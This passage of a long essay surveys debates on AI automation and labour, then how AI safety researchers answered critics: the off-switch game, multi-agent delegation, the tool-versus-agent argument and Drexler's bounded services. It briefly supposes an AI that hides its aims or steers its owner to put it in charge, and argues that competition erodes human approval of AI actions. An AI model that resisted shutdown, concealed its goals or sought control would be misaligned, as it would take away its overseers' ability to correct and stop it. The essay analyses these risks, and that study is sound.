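| Other jobs the saving supports, if 60 per cent of it becomes wages | 2 or 3 | 60 |

The factory's owner or its customers will spend the saving on other things, which supports jobs elsewhere, but the so-so machine saves very little. The table leaves out the people who build the machines, and the so-so machine would give them more work. It also leaves out any extra lamps that people buy when the price falls, an effect that favours the excellent machine.

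The owner would still buy the so-so machine, because the factory gains $200,000 and the workers' losses don't appear in its accounts. In an essay excerpted in MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken*, Acemoglu argued that markets neglect new tasks for a similar reason. Much of the benefit goes to workers whose wages rise and to other companies that copy the idea, so the inventor has too little incentive to create new tasks. He also thought researchers crowd into whichever approach is ahead, even if another would be more productive.

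So-so automation would explain how displacement could speed up while the economy grew slowly. American total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by almost 2 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970. Over the three decades before Acemoglu's essay, it grew by a little over 0.5 per cent a year.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) was more concerned with power. If a machine copies what a worker does, an employer can buy the machine and has less reason to give the worker a raise, but if the machine helps the worker do something new, the employer needs both. The title refers to the trap Brynjolfsson feared, in which machines replace so many workers that workers lose the economic and political power to improve their position.

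Brynjolfsson also argues that companies have had to share decisions and income with many people because knowledge has been hard to own. Mechanics take their knowledge of engines with them when they leave, and no one person can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized business. Software can store that knowledge in a form that one company owns. A fully automated economy could still pay everyone an income, but the recipients would have little power to stop the owners from changing their minds. Brynjolfsson compares this to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the bargain once they had grown powerful.

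This power depends on how easily an employer can replace a worker, whether with a machine or with another person. Even necessary workers can lack it. Hospitals, for example, cannot run without cleaners but pay them little because many other people could do the job.

Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating workers creates less wealth than complementing them. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to chanting over the sick. The Greeks would not have needed to work, and their clay pots would have been free, but their health and living standards would have remained far below ours, because most of the value created since then lies in things they didn't have. Similarly, replacing a bookshop's cashiers with robots would have cut costs a little, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

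Daedalus's list of automated jobs includes no inventors. If his machines had also matched the Greeks who designed ships and studied geometry, and had kept working at it, the Greeks might have ended up with much more than free pots. The thought experiment is therefore a much weaker argument against the laboratories' goal of building machines that can do research than against machines that copy routine jobs.

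Researchers, managers and governments all have reasons to prefer imitation. A professor who asks a student to copy a human skill knows the task is possible, because people already do it. A manager can swap a machine into an existing process and measure the saving, which is easier than redesigning the business. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. An American employer who pays a worker $100,000 also owes $7,650 in payroll tax, so a machine that does the same work for $105,000 saves the employer money even though it uses more resources.

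### The case against matching people

A footnote in *How AI Fails Us* applies similar reasoning to human parity, the point at which a machine does a task as well as a person. Siddarth and colleagues argue that a machine far below human level replaces hardly anyone. Near human level, companies switch to it for a small saving and workers lose out. Well above that level, most of the switching has already happened and each further improvement is a gain. They compare this pattern to the "uncanny valley", the dip in people's liking for artificial figures that look almost human, and conclude that trying to surpass people across a range of skills concentrates effort on "precisely the least productive direction for research".

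This describes the $4.80 machine well, but it concerns the effect of each improvement, not the total effect. The excellent machine displaces the same 100 workers. A technology that ends up far above human level may also have to pass through the valley first, so the harm depends on how long it stays there. The argument is strongest for technologies like the phone menu, which has been slightly worse than a receptionist for decades.

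Siddarth and colleagues also argued that a parity test would never have led anyone to invent video calls, which are among the best tools for communication but don't copy any human ability. They added that a machine can pass a Turing test because the judge is careless, and that if automation puts many people out of work, labour becomes cheap, so spending billions to replace it makes little sense.

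The critics approved of AlphaFold because it helped medical researchers and worked on a problem where computers already did better than people. DeepMind could check its predictions against laboratory measurements of real proteins. These gave it a demanding benchmark that didn't depend on human performance, and few problems have one as good.

### One worker's automation is another's augmentation

Brynjolfsson's own example of augmentation is a bulldozer, which makes its driver's labor worth far more than that of someone with a shovel. But one bulldozer also does the work of many people with shovels. In Brookings' *The Turing Transformation*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that machines normally complement some workers while replacing others, and that the effect on workers depends on whose task the machine takes over.

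London taxi drivers spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Phone maps automated that skill, and the drivers' wages fell, much as Brynjolfsson would expect. But the maps also let millions of other drivers do the same job without knowing the streets. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people later drove for Uber, though this comparison doesn't account for how many Uber drivers work only a few hours a week.

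Their model shows when such a change raises workers' total income. Suppose that a doctor spends half the day diagnosing and half treating patients, and brings in $1,000 after other costs. For every doctor there are two nurses who can treat but not diagnose, and who earn $600 a day each in other work. An AI system then takes over diagnosis, so all three can spend the whole day treating:

income per worker = $1,000 × 2 × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

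The 2 appears because treatment now fills the whole day instead of half. The letter b is the share lost because nobody does both halves of the job any more, and c is the share that pays for the AI. If b is 0.3 and c is 0.4, each worker earns $840. The doctor loses $160 and each nurse gains $240, so their combined income rises from $2,200 to $2,520. Without the nurses, the same machine would only threaten the doctor's pay.

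Agrawal and his colleagues assume that workers are scarce enough to collect the whole gain. If a single hospital employed all three and owned the AI, it could keep paying the nurses $600. Brynjolfsson was worried about this problem, and Uber's drivers face it because they depend on a company that controls the software and sets their terms. The model therefore shows that imitation can reduce inequality among workers, but not that it leaves workers as a group with enough power to claim their share.

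Their call-centre example is harder for the critics to explain, because the AI imitated people yet helped most of the workers who used it. A company gave its customer-service agents an AI that suggested what to say, based on what its best agents did. Brynjolfsson, with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that it raised productivity by about 14 per cent on average and by about a third among the least skilled agents, while the best agents gained almost nothing.

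Even a machine that takes over part of someone's job may make that person more valuable. The editor of an economics journal recalls in Conversable Economist (2026) that the internet spared him the walk to the library stacks. He kept his job and checked many more of the articles that authors cited.

### Replies to Acemoglu

Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* collects a forum led by Acemoglu's 2021 essay. Brynjolfsson agreed with Acemoglu about augmentation but argued that the real challenge was wages, not jobs. Two other contributors disagreed with Acemoglu more seriously.

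In *Technology Is Unlikely to Create Shared Prosperity*, published in Boston Review, Aaron Benanav doubted that automation was to blame. If companies were replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should have risen sharply, because fewer people would be making the same goods. But in American manufacturing it grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 2010 to 2019, compared with 3.1 per cent from 1950 to 1973. Workers also changed occupations unusually rarely. South Korea, Germany and Japan use more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States and employ larger shares of their workers in manufacturing. Benanav blamed slow growth in the world economy, which had left people stuck in bad jobs.

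So-so automation partly answers the point about productivity, since replacing people with machines that cost nearly as much adds little to the economy. But hours worked should still fall, so output per hour should rise even when total savings are small. So-so automation also doesn't explain the low rate of job changes, because displaced workers have to find other work. Benanav's evidence therefore makes it unlikely that automation was the main cause of America's troubles in the 2010s, although it may have done a good deal of harm in particular trades and towns.

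In Boston Review, the economist Daniel Susskind accepted that automation was a threat but wanted governments to prepare for its effects as well as try to prevent them. He noted that Acemoglu compared automation to climate change, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for higher temperatures. Acemoglu proposed only prevention, and dismissed the idea of building prosperity mainly on redistribution as "a fantasy". Susskind asked what would happen if 15 or 20 per cent of people had no work. He suggested guaranteed state jobs for those who need work to give their lives meaning, and income without work for those who find meaning elsewhere.

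Acemoglu answered in the essay that a democracy in which many people have no good job may not keep paying for redistribution. Brynjolfsson's free-trade example supports him. This is a reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but if the attempt to redirect AI fails, people without work will still need an income, however fragile the political support for it.

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that technology by itself has little effect on how companies divide their income, and that employers use it to take a larger share only when they already have too much power over wages. On this view, stronger unions would help workers more than different machines would. The hospital example is consistent with this, since the same AI could leave the nurses with $840 or $600. Brynjolfsson would reply that machines affect how much power a union has, because a strike achieves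 little if the hospital can run without the strikers.

### Whether anyone can choose from the menu

Acemoglu developed his case in *Power and Progress* (2023), written with Simon Johnson. They describe a "menu" of technologies from which society can pick those that complement workers. The economics blogger Noah Smith reviewed it and found no proof that the menu exists. He found no example in the book of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology for the sake of workers. He also doubted that inventors know in advance whether a machine will create more tasks than it destroys. Experts had predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but demand for them boomed.

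Smith pointed out that technologies that replace workers have often come with higher pay. Acemoglu and Johnson blame textile machines for holding down wages in early industrial Britain, but Chinese garment workers used later versions of those machines while their wages rose rapidly. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced American jobs and wages. Smith listed six later papers, on countries including Canada, Spain, Japan and Finland, that mostly found the opposite. Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more people, but their existing nurses worked fewer hours and earned less.

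Several of these papers studied companies that bought robots, and those companies may have grown by taking customers from rivals, who then laid people off. But one paper studied whole local labour markets and still found that automation generally increased employment, so the evidence is at least much more favourable to robots than Acemoglu's account suggests.

The climate comparison is a better argument for steering technology, since subsidies helped make solar panels cheap. However, officials can measure a power station's carbon emissions, while Acemoglu and Johnson admit that a digital technology's effects on wages are much harder to determine. They would subsidize technologies that raise labour's share, but Smith thought this would only give officials something else to guess. He preferred to tax income from capital and use the money to subsidize wages, so that companies would profit from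 finding ways to employ people without anyone having to forecast a technology's effects.

Brynjolfsson had already conceded most of this. He wrote that officials are unlikely to be able to sort technologies in advance into those that replace workers and those that complement them, because most do some of both. He suggested fairer taxes and support for training instead of rules about particular machines. The remaining dispute is over his advice that researchers replace the Turing test with benchmarks for things people cannot do alone. This might well produce more useful inventions, but whether workers would be better paid depends on how employers use them.

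### Young workers and their chatbots

The Anthropic Economic Index, published since February 2025, provides some evidence about AI itself. It sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by how people work with them. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task for Claude to complete, and as augmentation if the user learns from Claude, checks work with it or develops something with it step by step. Augmentation made up 57 per cent of conversations in the first report. By August 2025 automation led by 49 per cent to 47, and by November augmentation led again by 52 to 45. In the August data, automation made up 77 per cent of use by companies that had built Claude into their own software.

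These labels describe conversations rather than effects on jobs. A shopkeeper who has Claude write a whole website may not be replacing anyone, because the shop could never have afforded a designer. A manager who works through a report with Claude counts as augmentation, even if that means the manager doesn't hire an assistant.

Even so, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found the labels useful in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), which used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9 per cent. After allowing for events that affected whole companies, they estimated a relative decline of 13 per cent for the young workers. The decline was concentrated in occupations where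 people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, and young workers did not see a similar loss where people mostly used it to augment their work.

This is the best evidence that the distinction predicts who loses work, though it does not prove that AI was the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The three researchers found the same pattern when they left out technology companies, which makes these explanations less likely. By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. They ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. The youngest workers could still have lost earnings or hours without changing the average much, and Danish employers may have responded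 more slowly.

The American result supports Brynjolfsson's claim about how employers use machines more than his advice about what researchers should build. The conversations under both labels came from the same general-purpose models, so knowing that a laboratory had aimed for human-level performance would not have let anyone predict which occupations would lose young workers.

Programming is one of the exposed occupations. In the payroll records, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. A plausible reason is that AI can now write the routine code that companies used to give to junior developers. Someone still has to check whether the code is good, which is mostly work for senior developers. Hiring fewer junior developers may be a sensible saving for now, but most of the people who check a company's code learned how by writing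 code when they were junior.

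## How AI safety researchers received the critiques

AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, share much of the critics' unease about machines that act alone. Like the critics, they worry about whether people can check what machines do, and many fear above all that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. But few replied to the critics directly. The best-known exchange began when Acemoglu told people to stop worrying about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people at almost everything.

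### Few direct replies

Jordan's essay got the quickest response. Four days after he posted it, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Jordan's university, summarized it for safety researchers under the heading "Critiques" in *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (Shah, 2018). Shah agreed that the media overhyped both human-level AI and its dangers, though he worked on those dangers himself. He also agreed that in the near future people would build useful systems by working on them directly, without trying to give them human intelligence.

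Shah disputed Jordan's claim that human-imitative AI would not be sufficient. If people can work out how to build self-driving cars, he asked, why couldn't a machine with human intelligence do the same? He suggested one possible answer, that nobody knows how to give a machine all the data people can access, and wished Jordan had addressed the question. This is close to the best defence of Jordan's argument, since the problem at the clinic in his ultrasound story was more a lack of records than a lack of intelligence. Shah suspected that their real disagreement was about how near human-level AI was, or how early to start thinking about its risks, but he couldn't tell from the essay.

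Some safety research was already close to Jordan's interests. The first highlight in the same newsletter was a paper led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell that compared alignment to writing contracts. No contract can cover every situation, so people fall back on a shared sense of what society will accept, and the paper concluded that AI systems would have to learn this too. Another item described a program that helped a person land a simulated spacecraft, and the two did better together than either did alone. Shah found this interesting because the person was still necessary, whereas in most research on learning what people want, the person can leave once the machine has learned.

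Shneiderman seems to have drawn no comparable reply from safety researchers. His book pleased specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines. HFES said it echoed points they had been making for 40 years, starting in aviation. Researchers in human–computer interaction received Jordan less warmly. *Who understands alignment anyway* (2024), a blog post about their criticisms of alignment research, says many of them bristled when he called for a new "human-centric engineering discipline". Their own field had already spent decades studying how to design computers around people.

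*How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth and colleagues, also received little attention. Someone who linked to it on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, was surprised to find no earlier discussion of it there. The poster thought the paper echoed many of the forum's concerns, and used it to criticize alignment researchers for treating rapid AI progress as inevitable and for neglecting policy and economics. Most safety researchers may never have read the paper, so the lack of discussion doesn't show that they rejected it.

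### Machines that are unsure what people want

Siddarth and colleagues gave safety researchers more attention than they got in return. They credited Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, with an idea in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell thinks engineers make a basic mistake when they give a machine a fixed goal. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from people's behavior.

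Russell and three colleagues showed in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) that a machine has a reason to let people stop it if it is uncertain about what they want. To take an invented example, suppose someone asks a machine to tidy a project folder, and it considers deleting some old drafts. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that deleting them would be worth 10 points to the owner, and a 20 per cent chance that the owner needs them and would lose 30 points.

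| The machine's options | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Delete the drafts without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 |
| Leave the drafts alone | 0 |
| Ask, and delete them only if the owner agrees | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Asking is worth 6 points more than going ahead, so the machine should ask unless the interruption would do the owner more than 6 points of harm. For the same reason, it should let the owner switch it off, because an owner who tries to do so probably has information that the machine lacks.

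Siddarth and colleagues saw Russell's idea as a concession, because a machine that constantly checks with people has given up much of its autonomy. They wanted to take the idea further and thought it led towards digital plurality, because people are also unsure of their own goals and work them out by talking to one another. Russell's book discusses people who disagree or change their minds, but it treats these cases as complications, whereas the critics start from them.

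The concession is limited because the machine asks only while it is unsure. Once it has learned enough about its owner to estimate the chance of a mistake at 1 per cent, asking is worth only 0.3 points, and most owners would rather not be interrupted. Russell's machine could eventually become highly autonomous, like an assistant who no longer needs instructions.

Asking also helps only if the owner answers carefully. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If the owner of the project folder caught bad deletions at that rate, asking would be worth about 0.8 points instead of 6.

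### Many people and many machines

"The Off-Switch Game" involves one person and one machine. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that safety research had concentrated too much on this case. They asked how AI could lead to human extinction and examined 29 research areas that might help prevent it. They described people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and distinguished four kinds of delegation by the number of people and systems involved. The examples below are invented.

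| People | AI systems | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | A program runs a homeowner's heating | It misjudges what the homeowner finds comfortable |
| One | Several | One program runs the heating and another opens the windows | Each undoes the other's work |
| Several | One | A block of flats shares a heating program | The residents want different temperatures |
| Several | Several | Every household has a program that buys electricity when it is cheap | They all buy at once and overload the grid |

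In the last example, each program does what its owner wants and the result is still bad, as when the app in Jordan's example sent all the drivers to the same road. Critch and Krueger expect that even if one person began by delegating to one powerful system, many people would soon be delegating to many systems. Outsiders would want a share of control, the builders might disagree about how to use the system, and they or their rivals would have reasons to make more copies.

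Critch and Krueger gave evidence for both optimism and pessimism about how AI would develop. Governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But on 6 May 2010, competing companies' trading algorithms produced a sudden stock market crash. Critch and Krueger did not predict which precedent AI would follow, but they thought researchers should prepare for many-to-many delegation before society needs solutions.

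The critics would like much of what Critch and Krueger propose. Critch and Krueger want people with different politics and ideologies to oversee powerful systems. They judge delegation by whether people can understand a system, instruct it and regain control when something goes wrong, which is close to what Shneiderman asks for. They also argue that AI could threaten human survival without ever reaching human-level intelligence, so Jordan's doubts about human-level AI would not remove the danger they describe.

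Critch and Krueger worry most about systems they call "prepotent", which would change the world at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that people could not stop or reverse. They ask, "why not build highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead?" The critics could have asked the same question, but they object to autonomy, whereas Critch and Krueger object to systems that people cannot stop. By Critch and Krueger's standard, a robot vacuum cleaner is quite safe even though it is somewhat autonomous, while a worldwide network of simple programs might not be safe.

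Research on cooperative AI also overlapped with the critiques. In "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020), Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, argued that AI research should pay more attention to how machines cooperate with people and with one another. Chess and Go programs only have to beat an opponent, but a self-driving car joining a busy road has to infer what other drivers intend, signal its own plans and sometimes give way. Dafoe and his colleagues wanted machines to be better at understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and using institutions such as shared rules. Siddarth and colleagues thought growing interest in such work might reduce the worst harms of building machines to compete with people.

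Cooperative AI research addresses Jordan's complaint about machines that act in isolation, but it still allows for autonomy, since machines that negotiate with one another, like the cars Jordan and Hanson discussed, can act without human direction. The research also doesn't by itself give people any say in what the machines are for.

*How AI Fails Us* thanks Critch, Dafoe and Dafoe's co-author Tantum Collins for comments, which shows that the critics and safety researchers were in contact, but not that any of the three agreed with the paper. It counts safety researchers among people who accept autonomous AI as necessary or likely and try to limit the damage, and it warns that such work could do harm by making the laboratories look responsible. This description fits Critch and Krueger poorly, since they openly asked why anyone should build the most dangerous systems at all.

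### Acemoglu's article and Alexander's reply

In July 2021, five months before *How AI Fails Us* appeared, its co-author Acemoglu criticized the fear of superintelligence in a *Washington Post* article, *The AI we should fear is already here* (Acemoglu, 2021). He argued that people should fear what AI is now, not what it might become. He wrote that AI was already displacing workers, helping China monitor the Uyghurs, influencing bail decisions in American courts and distorting public debate. He called for society and government to oversee its use, and ended by telling readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". MIT News summarized the article as a case for oversight and did not mention superintelligence.

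The blogger Scott Alexander, who is not a safety researcher but often writes about the field, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He reduced the article to this argument:

- Some people think that AI may become dangerous.
- AI is already dangerous.
- Therefore AI will not become dangerous later.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Alexander compared the reasoning to saying that because climate change already causes wildfires, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. But he was wrong to say that the article contained no argument against fearing superintelligence. Acemoglu argued briefly that almost all progress so far was on narrow tasks and involved nothing close to true reasoning. If so, the danger from superintelligence is remote, and it makes sense to address the present harms first.

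That argument depends on how capable AI is, and Acemoglu's view of AI's capabilities has changed. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that people must have their heads in the sand to think AI is still a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together without understanding them. He praised AI's mathematical proofs but still worried about jobs. He did not say superintelligence was near, but he would now need a different reason to dismiss it.

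Alexander also checked the evidence for present harm. Acemoglu had written that companies that increase their use of AI by 1 per cent reduce their hiring by about 1 per cent. In the paper behind this figure, Acemoglu and his co-authors found that workplaces whose tasks suited AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but they found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied in 2025 are better evidence of job losses than anything Acemoglu had in 2021.

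The same year, Acemoglu acknowledged in *Harms of AI* (2021) that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the costs he described were imminent or substantial, but he thought it useful to understand them before they became harder or even impossible to reverse. Safety researchers make the same sensible argument about superintelligence.

Alexander did see an important difference between the two dangers. A cruel government that uses narrow AI to watch its citizens is misusing a tool, just as it is when it uses electricity to run its prisons. A superintelligent machine would be a new kind of actor, with aims that people only partly controlled. He thought this was reason enough for some researchers to study it separately.

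### Whether one worry crowds out another

Some of Alexander's readers suggested a better argument on Acemoglu's behalf. In its strongest form, it covers money as well as attention:

- The public has limited attention for the risks of AI, and funders have limited money.
- Attention and money that go to superintelligence are not available for present harms.
- Present harms matter more.
- Therefore people should spend less of both on superintelligence.

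Alexander answered the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He pointed out that people hardly ever argue like this about other subjects. Nobody says, for example, that the public should stop worrying about nuclear war because of today's smaller wars. He added that related worries can strengthen each other, as when reports of police brutality make people more interested in police who fake evidence. His first reply had included an example from AI, research into how programs reach their decisions, which could expose a biased parole system now and a machine that hides its aims later.

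Alexander said that long-term AI research depended on donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund. He expected that if the fund stopped paying for this research, it would support work on pandemics or nuclear war rather than on unemployment or biased algorithms.

His comparisons show that people seldom make this argument, but it could still be true. A regulator with ten inspectors can't have all ten checking hiring software for bias if some are testing whether chatbots help people make weapons. The point about donors is also dated, because governments now fund this work too. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a task force on the most advanced AI models, and it could have spent some of that on enforcing discrimination law.

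Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none at all, and then rated AI's risks and benefits. Two of the experiments measured how capable people thought AI was of causing catastrophe, and the items about existential threats raised these ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But those items did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still thought more likely than existential threats.

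The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, while an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

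Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at some of this institutional evidence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and split the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for that risk. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

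They found little support for either premise. ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risks. But they conceded that some trade-offs may exist. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing about extreme risks.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. More importantly, a list of what politicians did about present harms cannot show what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Comparing how regulators divided their staff and budgets before and after 2023 would be more informative.

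Competition for authority may explain why the argument makes people so angry, which a fixed budget doesn't. If a government invites people who warn of extinction to advise it, they gain influence over AI policy in general, and researchers who study bias lose it. If the advisers care less about bias, the subject suffers even if nobody cuts its budget. But this assumes that the two groups have separate concerns, which often overlap. Critch and Krueger, for example, wrote that fairness and accountability could become matters of human survival as AI grows more powerful.

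People who think the danger from superintelligence is imaginary have a simpler reason to call it a distraction. That reason holds only if the danger is in fact imaginary, so calling it a distraction can't settle whether it is real.

### Three disputes in one

Participants in these exchanges often mixed up three questions: what researchers should build, which harms matter most, and what companies are likely to build. People can agree on one and disagree on the others.

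The two sides agreed more about what to build than their tone suggested. Like the critics, Russell, Critch and Krueger want machines that people can correct or stop. The two sides differ over whether a machine that serves people well may eventually work with little human direction. Russell's design allows this, whereas Siddarth and colleagues want people to keep taking part in setting goals.

*Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to talk about AI's present risks instead of an AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths. This is a strong reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it, because nobody knows the true probability and the right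 amount also depends on how much the spending would reduce that probability.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does can make other threats to humanity worse. For example, if false stories spread by an algorithm kept governments from agreeing on how to contain a deadly pandemic, it would make little sense to classify the algorithm as only a present problem or only a future one.

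Alexander's readers objected that narrow AI could never turn into superintelligence. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, he agreed that a formula for parole decisions never would, but he distinguished the formula from the learning program that might produce it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself, and the same program could learn chess and shogi. Alexander expected learning programs to become steadily more general, though he admitted that his roughly even odds of human-level AI were little better than a guess.

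He has been right about the direction so far, since the same general-purpose models now write software and prove theorems. His forecast gives people who would prefer useful tools a reason to prepare for autonomous agents, which companies may build anyway, though it doesn't show that anyone should build human-level AI.

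## Competitive pressure towards autonomy, and control lost gradually

Companies may build autonomous agents even if most people would rather have good tools, because a company that waits for human approval can lose business to one that doesn't. If so, competition makes the critics' aim hard to keep. A second objection is that even if everyone takes Jordan's advice, a society could build well-connected infrastructure with no single machine in charge and still gradually lose control of it.

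### From tools to agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought programmers could leave out that last step and still have something extraordinarily useful.

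The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents. The word "want" is a figure of speech, since the pressure comes from the people who build and use the programs. The argument runs as follows:

- A machine that acts for itself does a job faster and more cheaply than one that waits for a person.
- A machine that chooses its own actions also learns and reasons better.
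- Companies and armies compete, so those that use tools will fall behind those that use agents.
- Agents will therefore replace tools unless something outside the competition prevents it.

An invented example shows the force of the first premise. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each human approval takes ten minutes.

| | Machine takes 1 minute a step | Machine takes 6 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
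| No approval | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A person approves every step | 550 minutes | 505 minutes |
| A person approves the plan and the result | 70 minutes | 25 minutes |

Making the machine ten times faster cuts the time the task takes by 90 per cent when it is unsupervised, but by only 8 per cent when it is fully supervised. Gwern bases this point on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, which says that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. As machines improve, people account for a larger share of the delay, and an employer gains more by removing them.

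Whether that gain is worth having depends on how long mistakes take to repair and how many of them a reviewer would catch. If one unsupervised task in 20 went badly wrong, and each failure took 200 hours to repair, repairs would take an average of 600 minutes per task. Spending 500 minutes per task on approvals would then save time overall if the reviewer caught every failure. But if the reviewer caught only 13.6 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the approvals would take 500 minutes and save about 82.

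Gwern gives the historical example of "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the computer proposed moves and the person picked among them. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. Chess is unusually favourable to the machine, however, because everybody agrees on what counts as winning, whereas a hospital planning a new ward must first decide what counts as success.

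The second premise is more original. A program that can choose its examples may need far fewer of them. Finding a boundary on a line to within one part in 1,000 takes roughly 1,000 examples picked at random, but only about ten if the program can pick each one at the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the boundary. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go from records of human games, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself and trying positions that had never appeared in those games. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can match any tool, provided it learns when acting doesn't help.

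But most of these actions take place during training or inside the computer. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times while controlling nothing but a Go board. The premise gives developers good reason to let machines experiment while they learn, but it doesn't establish whether the finished product should act without asking. The proof has a similar gap, because it compares what the two kinds of machine can achieve but doesn't account for the extra harm an agent can do.

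*Tools want to become agents* also raises the possibility that a very capable tool may recommend itself for control. If its owner asks for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan may be to put the tool in charge, since it is the most effective resource the owner has. The owner could still refuse, but would know that the alternative was less effective.

The third premise holds best in high-frequency trading and air combat, where a delay of a second can decide the outcome. Gwern concedes that laws, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents elsewhere, "but the pressure will always be there". The conclusion is therefore only that competition favors autonomy, and other forces may outweigh it.

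### Drexler's bounded services

Siddarth and colleagues cited a different forecast from within the AI safety community. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that society could have all the benefits of superintelligence without building a superintelligent agent. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

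Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services. The Alignment Forum's entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In Drexler's example, a translation program might benefit from knowing more psychology, history and chemistry than any person, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and would then stop. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence, much as Jordan's Martian finds intelligence in a city's food supply.

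The collection would include services that develop new services. Drexler reasons that AI will speed up human tasks one by one, including those that make up AI research, without any single machine having to rewrite itself. Shah (2019), summarizing the model, explained that AI could surpass human abilities in this way before anyone built a single general agent.

Drexler accepts that speed favours handing over what he calls tactical decisions, such as aiming a defensive missile. In strategy, quality matters more than speed. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, for example, even though the strategy provides for a response within minutes. A machine that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly when time is short. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where people approve the plan and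 the result. Drexler also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. Unless they are very confident that a machine will choose as they would want, the risks of handing over decisions grow and the benefits shrink as the decisions become higher-level.

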